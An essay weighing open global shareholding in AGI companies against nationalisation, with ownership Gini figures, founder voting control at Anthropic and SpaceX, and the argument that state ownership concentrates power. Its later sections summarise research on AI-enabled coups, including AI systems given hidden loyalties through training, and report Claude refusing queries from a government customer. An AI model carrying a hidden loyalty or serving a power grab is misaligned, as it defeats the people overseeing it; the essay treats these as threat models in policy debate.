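If all Americans owned a national project equally, its ownership would have a Gini coefficient of 0 among them, far below the 0.77 for their wealth and the still higher figure for their shareholdings. Someone who wants fairness among Americans and someone who wants fairness across the world can therefore reach opposite verdicts on the same project without either being mistaken.

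A rough calculation shows who gains and who loses. Americans hold 35.7% of the world's personal wealth, according to UBS's *Understanding the forces shaping wealth today*. Suppose that under open shareholding they would own the same percentage of the AGI companies, and that the richest 1% of Americans would own 54% of Americans' holdings, as they now do with publicly traded shares. If the companies paid out $350 billion a year, the money would be divided as follows.

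| Group | Share under open shareholding | Average per person | Share under a US national project | Average per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richest 1% of Americans (3.4 million) | 19% | $19,700 | 1% | $1,020 |
| Other Americans (339 million) | 16% | $170 | 99% | $1,020 |
| Everyone else (7.9 billion) | 64% | $29 | 0% | $0 |

The shares in the table are rounded and depend on its assumptions. Americans might well buy more than 36% of American companies, since investors tend to favour firms from their own country. Foreigners would then lose less from nationalisation, because they would have owned less to begin with.

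Most Americans would receive about six times as much from the national project as from open shareholding. Foreigners as a group would lose everything they would have received from open shareholding, but the $29 is an average. Under open shareholding, a Swiss investor with a large portfolio would receive thousands of dollars, while the worker in Manila would receive nothing. Rich people, American and foreign, would lose the most from nationalisation. People on ordinary incomes in Europe or Japan whose pension funds would have bought shares would also lose. Nationalisation would make almost no direct difference to the poorest half of the world, because few of them would have owned shares.

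The table also shows that two schemes with the same Gini can give foreigners very different shares of the money. A national project that shared 6% of its proceeds equally with the world would match open shareholding on the Gini, but foreigners would receive slightly under 6% of the money instead of 64%. To give foreigners 64%, the project would have to share about two thirds of its proceeds in this way. The money would be spread far more equally among foreigners than under OGI, since the worker in Manila would receive the same $29 as the Swiss investor.

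In that case each American would still receive about $365 a year, more than twice the $170 that most of them would average under open shareholding, because the national project would divide up what the richest 1% would otherwise have received. Domestic and global equity can therefore be compatible, but they conflict if the project's owners keep the proceeds at home. American voters would have an obvious reason to do that, since each would receive $1,020 instead of $365. Bostrom's worry about exclusion is strongest here, because the foreigners who would benefit from sharing have no vote on it.

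### A half stake

Under Sanders's half-stake plan, the Gini coefficient of the combined public and private holdings is at most the average of the two separate coefficients. The poorest 80% of people by combined holdings, for example, own at least as much of the public half as the 80% who own the least of it, and the same is true of the private half. The combined Lorenz curve therefore never falls below the average of the two separate curves.

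If the private half had a Gini of 0.90 to 0.92, as in Bostrom's estimate, the half-stake plan would have a Gini of at most 0.93 to 0.94. The true figure would probably be lower, because many Americans who own no shares would gain from the fund and many foreign shareholders would not.

So on this measure, a half stake would be at worst slightly more unequal than open shareholding, and it could look even better for companies that are not widely held. If a few founders and early investors own nearly all of a company, its Gini is close to 1, and giving Americans half of the company would lower that to 0.98 or less. Today's largest AI companies fall between these cases. Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are publicly traded, but Bostrom noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still private and that large institutions would have had to negotiate to buy in.

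The half-stake plan would still take something from foreigners. An American investor whose stake was halved would at least receive a claim on the public fund, while a Norwegian pension fund would lose half its stake and its members would receive nothing in return.

### Taxes on company profits

Bostrom also argues that the gap in favour of OGI "widens substantially" once governments tax the companies' profits and spend the money on their citizens. Governments would collect this tax both in the country where a company has its legal home and in the countries where shareholders declare their dividends and capital gains.

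The first kind of tax does not help Bostrom's argument much. In an appendix, he acknowledges that, by default, most of the tax revenue from a company goes to the country where it is incorporated. If the US government spends the revenue from American companies on Americans, the tax works like a small national project inside the open one, and 95.8% of the world's people get nothing from it.

The US federal tax on company profits is 21%. If the government spent all of that equally on Americans and shareholders received the other 79%, the Gini would be at most 0.91 to 0.93, by the same averaging rule as for the half stake, compared with 0.90 to 0.92 before the tax. It could also fall a little, because the spending would reach Americans who own no shares. Either way, the change would be too small to support the word "substantially".

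Taxes that other countries collect from their own shareholders are better evidence for his claim. If foreigners owned 64% of the shares, companies paid out all their profits after tax, and foreign governments took a fifth of the dividends, about 10% of the profits would reach foreign treasuries. That is more than the 4% to 6% that the national project would have to share to catch up. But most of the revenue would go to the countries where shareholders live, so Switzerland would collect far more per person than the Philippines. A company that reinvested its profits would also pay no dividends to tax, although governments could tax shareholders who sold at a gain.

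Bostrom adds that the gap may grow if several AGI companies compete, since competition would turn part of their profits into lower prices for customers everywhere, including people who own no shares. A government with a monopoly might charge more, though it might also charge less, as public utilities often do. The comparison is also a little uneven, because Bostrom counts the benefits that OGI would spread through taxes and prices but assumes that a national project would share nothing.

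### Larger countries

The same formula gives an awkward result when the country is not the United States. The table applies it to the IMF's population shares for 2025, assuming that the people of each country or group own equal shares of the whole project.

| Owners | Share of world population | Gini of ownership |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 4.3% | 0.96 |
| United States and euro area | 8.8% | 0.91 |
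| All 43 advanced economies | 13.9% | 0.86 |
| China | 17.5% | 0.83 |
| India | 18.2% | 0.82 |

A Chinese or Indian national project would distribute ownership less unequally than Bostrom estimates open shareholding would, so the argument against nationalisation depends on which nation does it. To match the Gini coefficient of world share ownership (0.90 to 0.92), a country needs 8% to 10% of the world's people, and only China and India have that many. The United States could reach that threshold by sharing ownership equally with the euro area.

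The number of people a project excludes is not enough to establish whether it is democratically legitimate. Few people who find the 95.8% figure persuasive would conclude that China should own AGI on everyone's behalf. Chinese citizens could formally own equal shares of the project but have no power over what it did, because they cannot vote their government out. India holds competitive elections, so an Indian project would have a better claim to represent its owners, but it would still exclude almost 82% of humanity.

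### Control is harder to divide than money

Bostrom applies the figure of 0.96 to influence as well as to financial gains. For influence it is a minimum, because it assumes that all Americans would have equal power over the project, which he calls optimistic. The comparison is therefore too favourable to nationalisation on this point. If Americans' influence were as unequal as their wealth, with a Gini of 0.77, the formula for unequal owners would give 0.99 for the world. If a president and a few officials made all the decisions in secret, the figure would be almost exactly 1.

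The Gini for income can also make open shareholding look more equal than it is, because it does not measure voting power. Bostrom's model allows several classes of share with the same claim on profits but different voting power. In his illustration, the strongest class has 1,000 votes per share and the weakest has one. If 1% of the shares were of the strongest class and the rest were of the weakest, the owners of that 1% would receive 1% of the profits and cast 91% of the votes. Bostrom wants votes to be widely distributed too, but he suggests that the strongest shares might go to founders or other "key parties".

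Most small investors do not cast their own votes. Bostrom cites research from 2017 which found that three asset managers, BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street, together controlled about a quarter of the votes in the large American companies of the S&P 500. He compares this to representative democracy, where citizens also leave decisions to a few people acting for them. The comparison is weak in one respect, because voters choose representatives for what they promise to do with power, whereas most people choose an index fund for its low fees, and somebody with ten times the savings has ten times the weight.

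Even an accurate Gini coefficient for votes would be a poor guide to control, because a decision, such as whether to release a model, cannot be divided among shareholders as a dividend can. If one shareholder has 51% of the votes and a million others share the remaining 49%, the million lose whenever the large shareholder disagrees with them. Foreigners with 64% of the votes could in principle outvote all the Americans, but only if they agreed with each other, and investors in Riyadh, Tokyo and Frankfurt may want different things.

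Under OGI, the American government, as host, would keep its power to forbid a product or to halt the development of more advanced models until they meet its safety standards. Bostrom sees this as a strength because a risky step would need the agreement of both the company and the government, whereas a national project would need only the government's. People outside the United States would gain a limited kind of inclusion. Foreign shareholders with enough votes could block a release that Washington wanted, unless it overrode them by law, but they could not force a release that Washington had banned.

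## The case for shares open to investors worldwide

Bostrom calls OGI "basically the status quo". He says he is not strongly convinced of it and developed it so that people could compare it with other plans. Companies would go on building AGI under government regulation, as they do today, but more people could buy their shares, their boards would be stronger, and governments would find it harder to seize the companies. He intends the arrangement to last only until superintelligence arrives, when the world may need quite different institutions.

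### How the model works

Bostrom does not take sides on whether one company or several should build AGI. If several did, they would compete much as they do now, and an investor who could not tell which would win could buy shares in all. If only one did, the host government would help it gain a large lead. Officials could subsidise it, restrict competitors' access to advanced chips, refuse to license anyone else, and waive antitrust law so that it could buy its rivals. That lead would let the company pause to test a dangerous system without losing customers to a less careful competitor. But with only one company, it would matter much more who votes its shares.

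In Bostrom's illustration, each share carries one, ten or 1,000 votes. Anyone in the world could buy the one-vote shares, and the company could reserve the others for citizens of countries that accept a common framework for responsible AI. Bostrom also suggests capping any one country's holding, perhaps at 20%. If 1% of the shares carried 1,000 votes each and the rest carried one, a country that reached the 20% cap by buying only one-vote shares would receive 20% of the profits but cast less than 2% of the votes.

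The host government would regulate the company, but Bostrom thinks ordinary rule-making may be too slow, because AI could advance faster than officials can draft rules. He suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials who work inside the company, or a formal partnership. In return, the government would promise not to nationalise the company, single it out for punitive taxes or make foreigners sell their shares.

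### Protection against seizure

Investors would need those promises because governments would be tempted to seize an AGI company. It might earn enormous profits while employing few people, and voters might blame it for the loss of their jobs. Bostrom therefore proposes several protections. Political leaders would pledge to respect the company's property, ideally in laws and treaties. The company would keep some of its data centres and intellectual property abroad, so that the US government could not seize everything. If the US government broke its pledge, the countries hosting the data centres could seize them. Politicians and rich people who owned shares would also have a financial reason to oppose a takeover.

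His most unusual proposal is a set of halt keys. Each of M countries would hold a cryptographic key and use it to sign regular messages to American data centres, which would run only while they received messages from at least N countries. Stopping the data centres would require at least M − N + 1 countries to withhold their messages, or six if M is nine and N is four.

Halt keys would give foreign governments real power over AGI, if they worked. A government that had seized the data centres would try to remove the mechanism, so engineers would have to build it into hardware that was very hard to alter. Countries holding keys might also use them to extract a trade concession, for example. An American president would need a strong reason to let other countries switch off America's most important computers.

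The US Constitution's rule on just compensation also protects foreign shareholders. Bostrom thinks this protection may be more reliable than a treaty, because Congress can override a treaty by passing a later law, and other countries then have no remedy in American courts. He acknowledges exceptions. During the Great Depression, the government cancelled contract clauses that promised payment in gold, and the Supreme Court upheld the cancellation by five votes to four. The government can also use emergency laws to freeze foreigners' assets.

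Compensation would protect investors' money but not their influence. If the US government took over Anthropic at a fair price, a Norwegian pension fund would be paid for its shares but lose its votes. The Constitution therefore offers little support for the part of Bostrom's argument about who has a say.

Critics also doubt that any government could make its promises believable. A summary of the OGI debate on the discussion forum LessWrong includes this objection about both the United States and China. The Chinese state limits foreign investment and has a lot of control over companies. Bostrom replies that this problem makes OGI less likely, but no less desirable. He adds that foreigners still buy American financial products such as bonds, so they must expect the United States to honour its commitments. But buying a bond takes less trust, because a government that defaults will struggle to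 borrow again, while one that seized AGI might never need foreign investors again.

The promises would also have a democratic drawback, because OGI would include foreigners partly by limiting what Americans could decide for themselves. Foreigners would have little reason to rely on a law against nationalising AGI companies if Congress could easily repeal it. But if treaties, foreign data centres and halt keys made a takeover almost impossible, American voters would lose a choice that many of them may want, judging by Verasight's poll on the half-stake plan.

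### What the model offers people outside the host country

Bostrom argues that OGI is more inclusive partly because of his Gini comparison and partly because he expects it to give foreigners more ways to influence AGI. Their governments could buy voting shares. If the company were a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance a public purpose against profit, those governments could sue it in American courts for neglecting that purpose. China might compete less desperately if it owned part of the leading American company, though Bostrom expects this to make a Chinese project only slightly less urgent.

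When he asks "compared to what?" about the poor, he also compares OGI with a privately held company, which he thinks would probably give them even less influence. If governments, charities or religious organisations bought shares on behalf of poor people, those people could also decide democratically how the shares are voted.

Buying shares for everyone would be expensive. At its offer price in November 2026, Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion including staff options and similar claims, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). That is about $183 for each person in the world. The Philippine government would have to spend about $21 billion to give the country's roughly 115 million people the share they would have if all humanity owned Anthropic equally. Because the government would pay market value, the purchase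 would not make Filipinos richer at first. They would also gain almost no influence, because of how Anthropic distributes its votes.

### Who owns and votes the shares

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were all private when Bostrom wrote his paper. One reader commented that ordinary people could hardly buy a significant share of an AGI company, and that making the companies list on a stock exchange would be a key step towards OGI. Two of the three have since listed without any law requiring it. Musk's rocket company SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and listed on the Nasdaq exchange in June. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

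Anthropic's public shareholders own much of the company but do not control it. Their shares carry one vote each, but all such shares together have only 49.9% of the votes on general matters (Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*). A single special share carries the other 50.1%. It is held by a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders, and a majority of the seven decides how to vote it, so any four can outvote all the other shareholders (Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live*). The founders also own about 1.7 billion ordinary shares and options, roughly a tenth of the company. They would keep the 50.1% even if they sold these, because the special share's votes do not depend on their financial stake (UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*).

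The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body, elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company and are supposed to keep it to its public purpose, but no electorate chooses them. The founders' special share could last for decades. It begins to lapse only when fewer than three founders have remained in their joint company for 90 consecutive days, and a 450-day transition follows, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident*. After that, directors would serve staggered three-year terms, so shareholders could replace them only slowly (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

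Elon Musk controls SpaceX. He held 85.1% of the votes before the listing, mainly because the founder's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that he can choose the entire board. Fortune (2026) reported that overseers of large public pension funds in California and New York complained that he owned only 42% of the equity and that nobody could dismiss him without his own votes. Bostrom expects many ordinary people to take part in OGI through pension funds like these.

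The public has been able to buy shares in Alphabet and Meta for many years, though Bostrom noted in 2025 that a few people held the controlling stakes in both. Alphabet's shareholders also own part of a competitor, Anthropic, through Google's stake. At the offer price, that stake and Amazon's were each worth more than $100 billion.

OpenAI is still private and now expects to list in the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes (2026), *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*). Altman said in September that it would not rush to go public (Estrada (2026), *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*). It is also trying to raise up to $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. It lowered both targets because investors were less interested than it had hoped. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit foundation kept about a quarter of the shares and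 the power to appoint the board, while Microsoft held slightly more than a quarter. Later fundraising will have reduced both stakes.

### How far foreigners can buy

Foreigners with money can buy into most of these companies. SoftBank of Japan and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, already own part of OpenAI and were discussing a further investment this autumn, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC joined a $26 billion private sale of Anthropic shares alongside the listing.

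Small investors abroad had less access. SpaceX's *Prospectus for the public offering to retail investors* (2026) lists Germany, France, Spain, the Netherlands, Denmark, Sweden and Norway as countries where they could apply for shares directly. Small investors in those seven countries could together get at most 10% of the shares initially on offer. SpaceX also made public offers in Britain, Switzerland, Canada, Australia and Japan. All twelve countries are rich, and small investors in most other countries had to wait until trading began, when the price was higher. SpaceX's shares opened at $150, up from an offer price of $135, and Anthropic's opened at $111.50, up from $83. Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026) reports that Anthropic reserved up to 20% of its offering for small investors, which was at most about 1.5% of the company.

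Larger foreign holdings can draw scrutiny from the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments for risks to national security. Bostrom describes its powers over defence contractors, and AGI would give the committee at least as much reason for concern. CFIUS can stop a foreigner from acquiring control of a company, and sometimes from acquiring a significant minority stake. It can also approve an investment with conditions, such as a cap on foreign ownership or limits on foreign investors' votes and access to information.

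CFIUS wouldn't stop a teacher in Nairobi from buying ten Anthropic shares through a broker, but it could block a foreign state that wants a seat on the board. Foreigners can invest most easily when their money brings them no influence. Bostrom's 20% cap for each country would be generous compared with these restrictions, especially for China. He recognises that the purest version of OGI may need special waivers for investors from countries that are under American sanctions or have poor relations with the United States.

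### Wealth, fund managers and profit

The simplest objection to OGI is that it gives people votes in proportion to their wealth. But at SpaceX and Anthropic, even wealthy investors cannot buy a say in decisions. A foreign fund could spend $100 billion on Anthropic's public shares and still lose every contested vote to four of the founders.

Founder control also weakens the objection that BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street would have too much power. Together they cast about a quarter of the votes in S&P 500 companies, but they cannot outvote Musk or Anthropic's founders. They could become powerful at Anthropic once the special share lapsed, because index funds buy shares in companies that join an index, and Anthropic could qualify for the Nasdaq-100 after 15 days of trading. Even then, the trust would normally elect most of the board. Fund managers could reduce their own power through pass-through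 voting, which lets savers direct the votes attached to their savings.

Another worry is that shareholders would put profit ahead of the safety the public wants. One of Bostrom's readers pointed to tobacco and fossil fuel companies, which acted against the public interest for profit. Bostrom replied that government officials and the heads of universities and charities also misuse their positions, so a critic would have to show that companies are worse. He also expects AGI shareholders to care about more than profit, because the company's products could change their own lives profoundly. This is plausible for savers who vote directly, but less so for fund managers whose clients compare returns every year.

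Founders can be more or less cautious than their shareholders. Meta spent years resisting shareholders who tried to raise children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle concerns about the issue (The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*). Anthropic's founders want control so that they can be more cautious. The company warned investors that its decisions might conflict with their financial interests, and Dario Amodei, its chief executive, promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*). Founder control makes safety depend heavily on the character of a few people whom the other shareholders did not choose.

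Amodei's promise will also be expensive to keep. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. That is thirteen times its annualised third-quarter revenue. It had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the listing and owes about $70 billion of the total within a year, so it could probably afford a short pause. A long pause would leave it with the bills and much less income, regardless of who held the votes.

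### The windfall for founders and early investors

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, objects to OGI because he thinks the founders and early investors of AGI companies have made human extinction more likely, and that Bostrom's plan would reward them for it. Dai says he turned down an invitation to invest in Anthropic when it was worth about $1 billion, because he did not want to encourage another AI laboratory. The shares outstanding at its listing were worth about 1,100 times as much, though an early investor's gain would be smaller because Anthropic has issued many new shares since.

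Bostrom answers that these people invested under the existing rules, so there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them more. He suggests, for example, an extra 10% tax on incomes or capital gains above $1 trillion, or above 1% of GDP. Neither threshold would affect Anthropic's founders. Each had about 240 million shares and options, worth roughly $20 billion at the offer price, while 1% of American GDP is about $318 billion. OGI would allow a much lower threshold, provided the tax rate did not approach 100%. The founders have also pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times, but they would choose who benefits.

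Dai's objection is stronger against OGI than against Sanders's plan, which would halve the founders' stakes. But full nationalisation at market value would also reward early investors, and pay them immediately.

### How closely the companies match the model

The companies share profits in a way that comes fairly close to Bostrom's model. Anyone with savings and a suitable broker can now own part of Anthropic, SpaceX, Alphabet or Meta, and large foreign investors have bought into OpenAI. A US national project that kept its proceeds at home would take away foreigners' opportunity to share in the profits.

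Votes are distributed far less widely than Bostrom wanted. LessWrong's comparison of governance models, which fills some gaps with its own judgments, lists the host government and the heads of the laboratories as those who would control an OGI project. By that description, investors would share the benefits of AGI without directing its development, even if the model worked as intended.

Bostrom objects that a national project would exclude 95.8% of humanity from influence, but his case against nationalisation is weakened because foreign shareholders have almost no influence at Anthropic or SpaceX now. If an elected government replaced the founders, American voters would gain a say and foreigners would lose little voting power. Foreigners would also lose their share of the profits and a company that could refuse a dangerous order from Washington. How much such a refusal would help them depends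 on whether the founders would use their independence to benefit people abroad, who cannot make them do so.

Selling more one-vote shares would not give foreigners a real say. Anthropic's trust is a more promising model, because it elects most of the board through a single share, however many shares others own. A body representing many countries could hold a similar share on behalf of people who will never be able to invest. Bostrom suggests that a UN-controlled vehicle might hold some of the shares, but ordinary shares would give it little power. It could get a board majority only if the founders agreed or Congress compelled them, and if CFIUS accepted foreign control of a company that Washington considers vital to US security.

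## The case that state ownership would concentrate power

Opponents of nationalising AGI argue that a few officials would run the project and could use AGI to stay in power. They dispute an assumption usually made by people who want to nationalise it for democratic reasons, that voters would control whatever the government controlled. Even if Congress made every American an equal owner, the president's appointees would still decide each day what the systems did.

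Voters rely on elections, courts and Congress to restrain officials. These restraints work partly because officials need the cooperation of many people, who may refuse to help them break the law. AGI could make most of those people unnecessary.

### Why rulers need other people's cooperation

In December 2024 President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Within hours, lawmakers got inside and voted to end it. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April. It attributed his failure partly to citizens who resisted and to soldiers and police who carried out their orders half-heartedly.

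A ruler who wants to keep power illegally needs soldiers and police to arrest opponents, officials to process the orders, and engineers to keep the electricity on. The ruler also needs money, most of which comes from taxing workers. If enough of these people refuse, the attempt fails, and a ruler who expects them to refuse may never try.

AGI could do much of the work of officials and soldiers without refusing orders. It would probably replace officials first, because a ruler would need huge numbers of robots or drones to replace an army. It could also read every citizen's messages, which no police force has ever had enough staff to do. A government that owned AGI might also depend less on taxpayers, since it would get its revenue from the project. Citizens, meanwhile, would depend on the government for their dividends.

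*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, describes three ways a small group could use AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. Leaders could openly build military or government AI systems that obey them personally, which would leave nobody in the chain of command to disobey. Someone with access to the training process could give a system a hidden loyalty that would remain when the army or the civil service adopted the system. Or a small group could keep the best systems to itself and secretly use them for strategy, hacking and weapons design on a vast scale.

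Company executives could do some of this too, and *AI-Enabled Coups* also covers them. But a national project would give one person control of both an army and the AI systems. Without such a project, a president must get the systems from a company, whose chief executive has no army.

A government project would also be harder to stop than a company. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* notes that a government can take over a company that is becoming extremely powerful, or threaten to, but that this restraint does not apply to a project the government leads. Other countries could threaten war, or withhold parts needed to make chips, until the leading country shared its models. That would be dangerous, and those countries would be protecting themselves rather than American voters.

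### One project compared with several

Nationalisation would concentrate power most if the government also merged the companies. Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), which they call a rough research note, considers a merger of all Western AGI development.

People who make this case expect a single project to have far more resources than any one company would, and no Western competitors. Competitors help expose misconduct because they employ people with the expertise to spot it and have a commercial reason to make it public.

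People outside the project would probably have worse AI. Companies that compete for customers release good models quickly and keep prices down, because otherwise they lose business. A single project could keep its best model to itself for a year without losing customers. Journalists, judges and opposition politicians would then have much weaker tools than the officials they were trying to watch.

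The project would also be closer to the government. There is only one president, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, and a president can supervise one project more closely than several. All of this would make a coup easier, because fewer outsiders could detect a hidden loyalty and nobody else in the West would have comparable systems with which to resist.

The benefits of merging are harder to judge. Western companies would stop racing each other, but regulation might slow that race without a merger. Competition can push companies to publish safety research and scrutinise each other's systems. With the government's help, a single project might guard its models better, but China might respond by speeding up its own development and trying harder to steal American models.

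Hadshar and Davidson conclude that it is very unclear whether merging AGI projects into one would be good or bad. Their best guess is that it would probably be bad on balance, because it would concentrate power. They say they could be wrong if the government can secure one project but not several, if regulation fails to slow the race between companies, or if somebody designs a single project that is much safer than any they have seen.

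Their guess also depends on how likely other disasters are. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong goals below 10%, and acknowledge that someone with a higher estimate might weigh the risks differently. Someone who shares the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger's higher estimate could accept everything they say about power and still want a merger, if it made catastrophe less likely.

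Hadshar and Davidson compare numbers of projects, not who owns them. If the US government helped one private company gain an overwhelming lead, as Bostrom's model allows, power would be highly concentrated even though the company had private shareholders. Under Sanders's half-stake plan, several companies would keep competing, but one commission would cast the public's votes in all of them. Someone who gained control of the commission could influence every board, though engineers at rival companies could still notice if a model behaved suspiciously. The argument is strongest against a government that takes over all the companies and merges them, and much weaker against a public laboratory working alongside private ones.

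### Markets and free speech

Adam Thierer rejects outright ownership, equity stakes and profit-sharing partnerships in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, published the week after Sanders's Senate speech. He argues that all three assume AI is too important to leave to competitive markets, and that each would have officials decide which firms deserve support and which technical solutions to develop.

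Thierer prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Apart from any gains in efficiency, these are harder to use against a single critic. An official who can withhold money or contracts from one company can punish it for what its executives say.

Thierer groups together schemes that would give officials very different amounts of power. A fund without voting rights, like the one Kalash proposes, would not let officials choose which models a company builds. And only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so the market Thierer wants to protect already gives them a great deal of power.

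He also warns about speech and freedom, where the case against full ownership is stronger. Suppose a president wants an AI model to stop criticising him. If a private company runs the model, the president needs a law or an order, which the company can challenge in court under the First Amendment's protection of free speech. If the government runs the model, he only needs to instruct the director, and American courts generally let the government choose what it says in its own name. Millions of people who used the model to follow the news might never notice the change.

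Public ownership does not have to concentrate power. The BBC is publicly owned and often reports things that embarrass British governments. But its audience can turn to other broadcasters, while people might have no good alternative to a single national AGI.

### What happened when a company refused

Bostrom expects the company and the government to restrain each other under OGI, even if the company tried to use its AGI to seize power. This check would fail if the executives and the government wanted the same dangerous thing, or if the government could force the company to agree.

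The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how much a company's refusal can achieve. It began when the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model, Claude, for "all lawful uses", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Anthropic objected to two of them, mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. After negotiations failed, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain, and made the designation formal on 3 March 2026. The designation allows the Pentagon to bar its contractors from using Anthropic's products in Pentagon work.

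Hegseth relied on two laws, and Anthropic sued over both. In August a federal court in California ruled for Anthropic on one of them. It found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against the company for speaking publicly about AI policy, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law, by two votes to one.

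The appeals court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges also resolved ambiguities in the law in the government's favour because of national security. Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had said that a potential operation would violate its terms of use. The Pentagon worried that people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority found this concern reasonable and ruled that a supplier could be a risk without intending harm. The dissenting judge thought the law required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer add that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals.

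Anthropic asked the court to reconsider, and 17 former senior security officials who had served under presidents of both parties supported its request. They argued that the ruling would let this and future governments punish "any company that falls out of favor". Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November.

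The Pentagon lost access to a good model when Anthropic refused, but it says eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed in May to put their systems on its classified networks for "lawful operational use". A single company can keep its own model out of a programme, but it can't stop the programme unless the other companies also refuse.

Still, the refusal had some value that a national project would lose. The argument took place in public, and judges had to give reasons for their decisions. Anthropic also had other customers, and raised a record sum on the stock market eight weeks after losing the appeal. The head of a national project who objected to mass surveillance would have no other customers and no standing to sue over the order. The president could replace them with someone more obedient, and the public might never learn why.

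The Pentagon's side also has a good democratic argument. Unelected executives tried to stop an elected government from doing things that the law allowed. If Americans dislike AI surveillance, Congress can ban it, and the ban will apply whichever company supplies the model. But legislators wrote much of the law on surveillance when watching people took a lot of staff, so "all lawful uses" may include some that Congress has never considered.

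### Executives, officials and the law

Supporters of public ownership can generalise this argument, because the law restrains officials more than it restrains private executives. The Bill of Rights limits what the American government can do to people but mostly does not apply to private companies. Congress can set a public project's purpose by statute, approve its budget each year and demand regular reports. It can also ban the project from activities that are legal for companies, such as paying for political advertisements.

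On paper, Congress could control a national project more tightly than it now controls any AI company. But to use its powers, Congress needs to know what the project is doing. The army hid the Manhattan Project from nearly all of Congress, and a president might classify much of an AGI project as well. These powers also depend on judges, who may be reluctant to interfere. The majority in the Anthropic case deferred to the government over a purchasing decision, and judges would probably defer at least as much over a secret programme to build AGI.

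The bigger problem is enforcement. Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had become very powerful. A company with AGI might ignore a regulator too, so private ownership alone does not solve this. But if several companies had similar systems, the government could use the other companies' systems against one that broke the law. If the government's own project broke the law and nobody else had comparable AI, Congress and the courts would have to rely on officials and soldiers to refuse orders, and by then AGI might have replaced many of them.

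### Who decides now

Company executives currently decide which models to build and release, and the government has few formal powers over those decisions. A June 2026 presidential order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing of AI models, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

The voluntary accord of 29 September did little to change this. Google, xAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI agreed to work with independent auditors, who would assess whether AI systems behave as intended. The companies also promised to try to stop their systems from hacking into others, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reports. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", but it seems to have no legal force.

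On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force ("super intelligence" is his preferred term for AI). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it with three other officials, and they report to the president and his chief of staff, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). At first it was unclear whether the task force would oversee the accord. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reported that nothing in the early announcements gave it a role in enforcement.

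The task force's role became clearer on 15 October, when it adopted a charter and gave itself 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton would help run a working group on the accord. Emil Michael, an undersecretary at the Pentagon, would build a system for companies to report breaches, hacks and other failures. The task force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late reports, but did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first meeting.

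The accord got deadlines on 3 December, when US officials met the companies that signed it. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the deadlines.

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It is also to announce how it will introduce internal controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls. An independent committee of its board should also have met to review whether it is complying with the accord.

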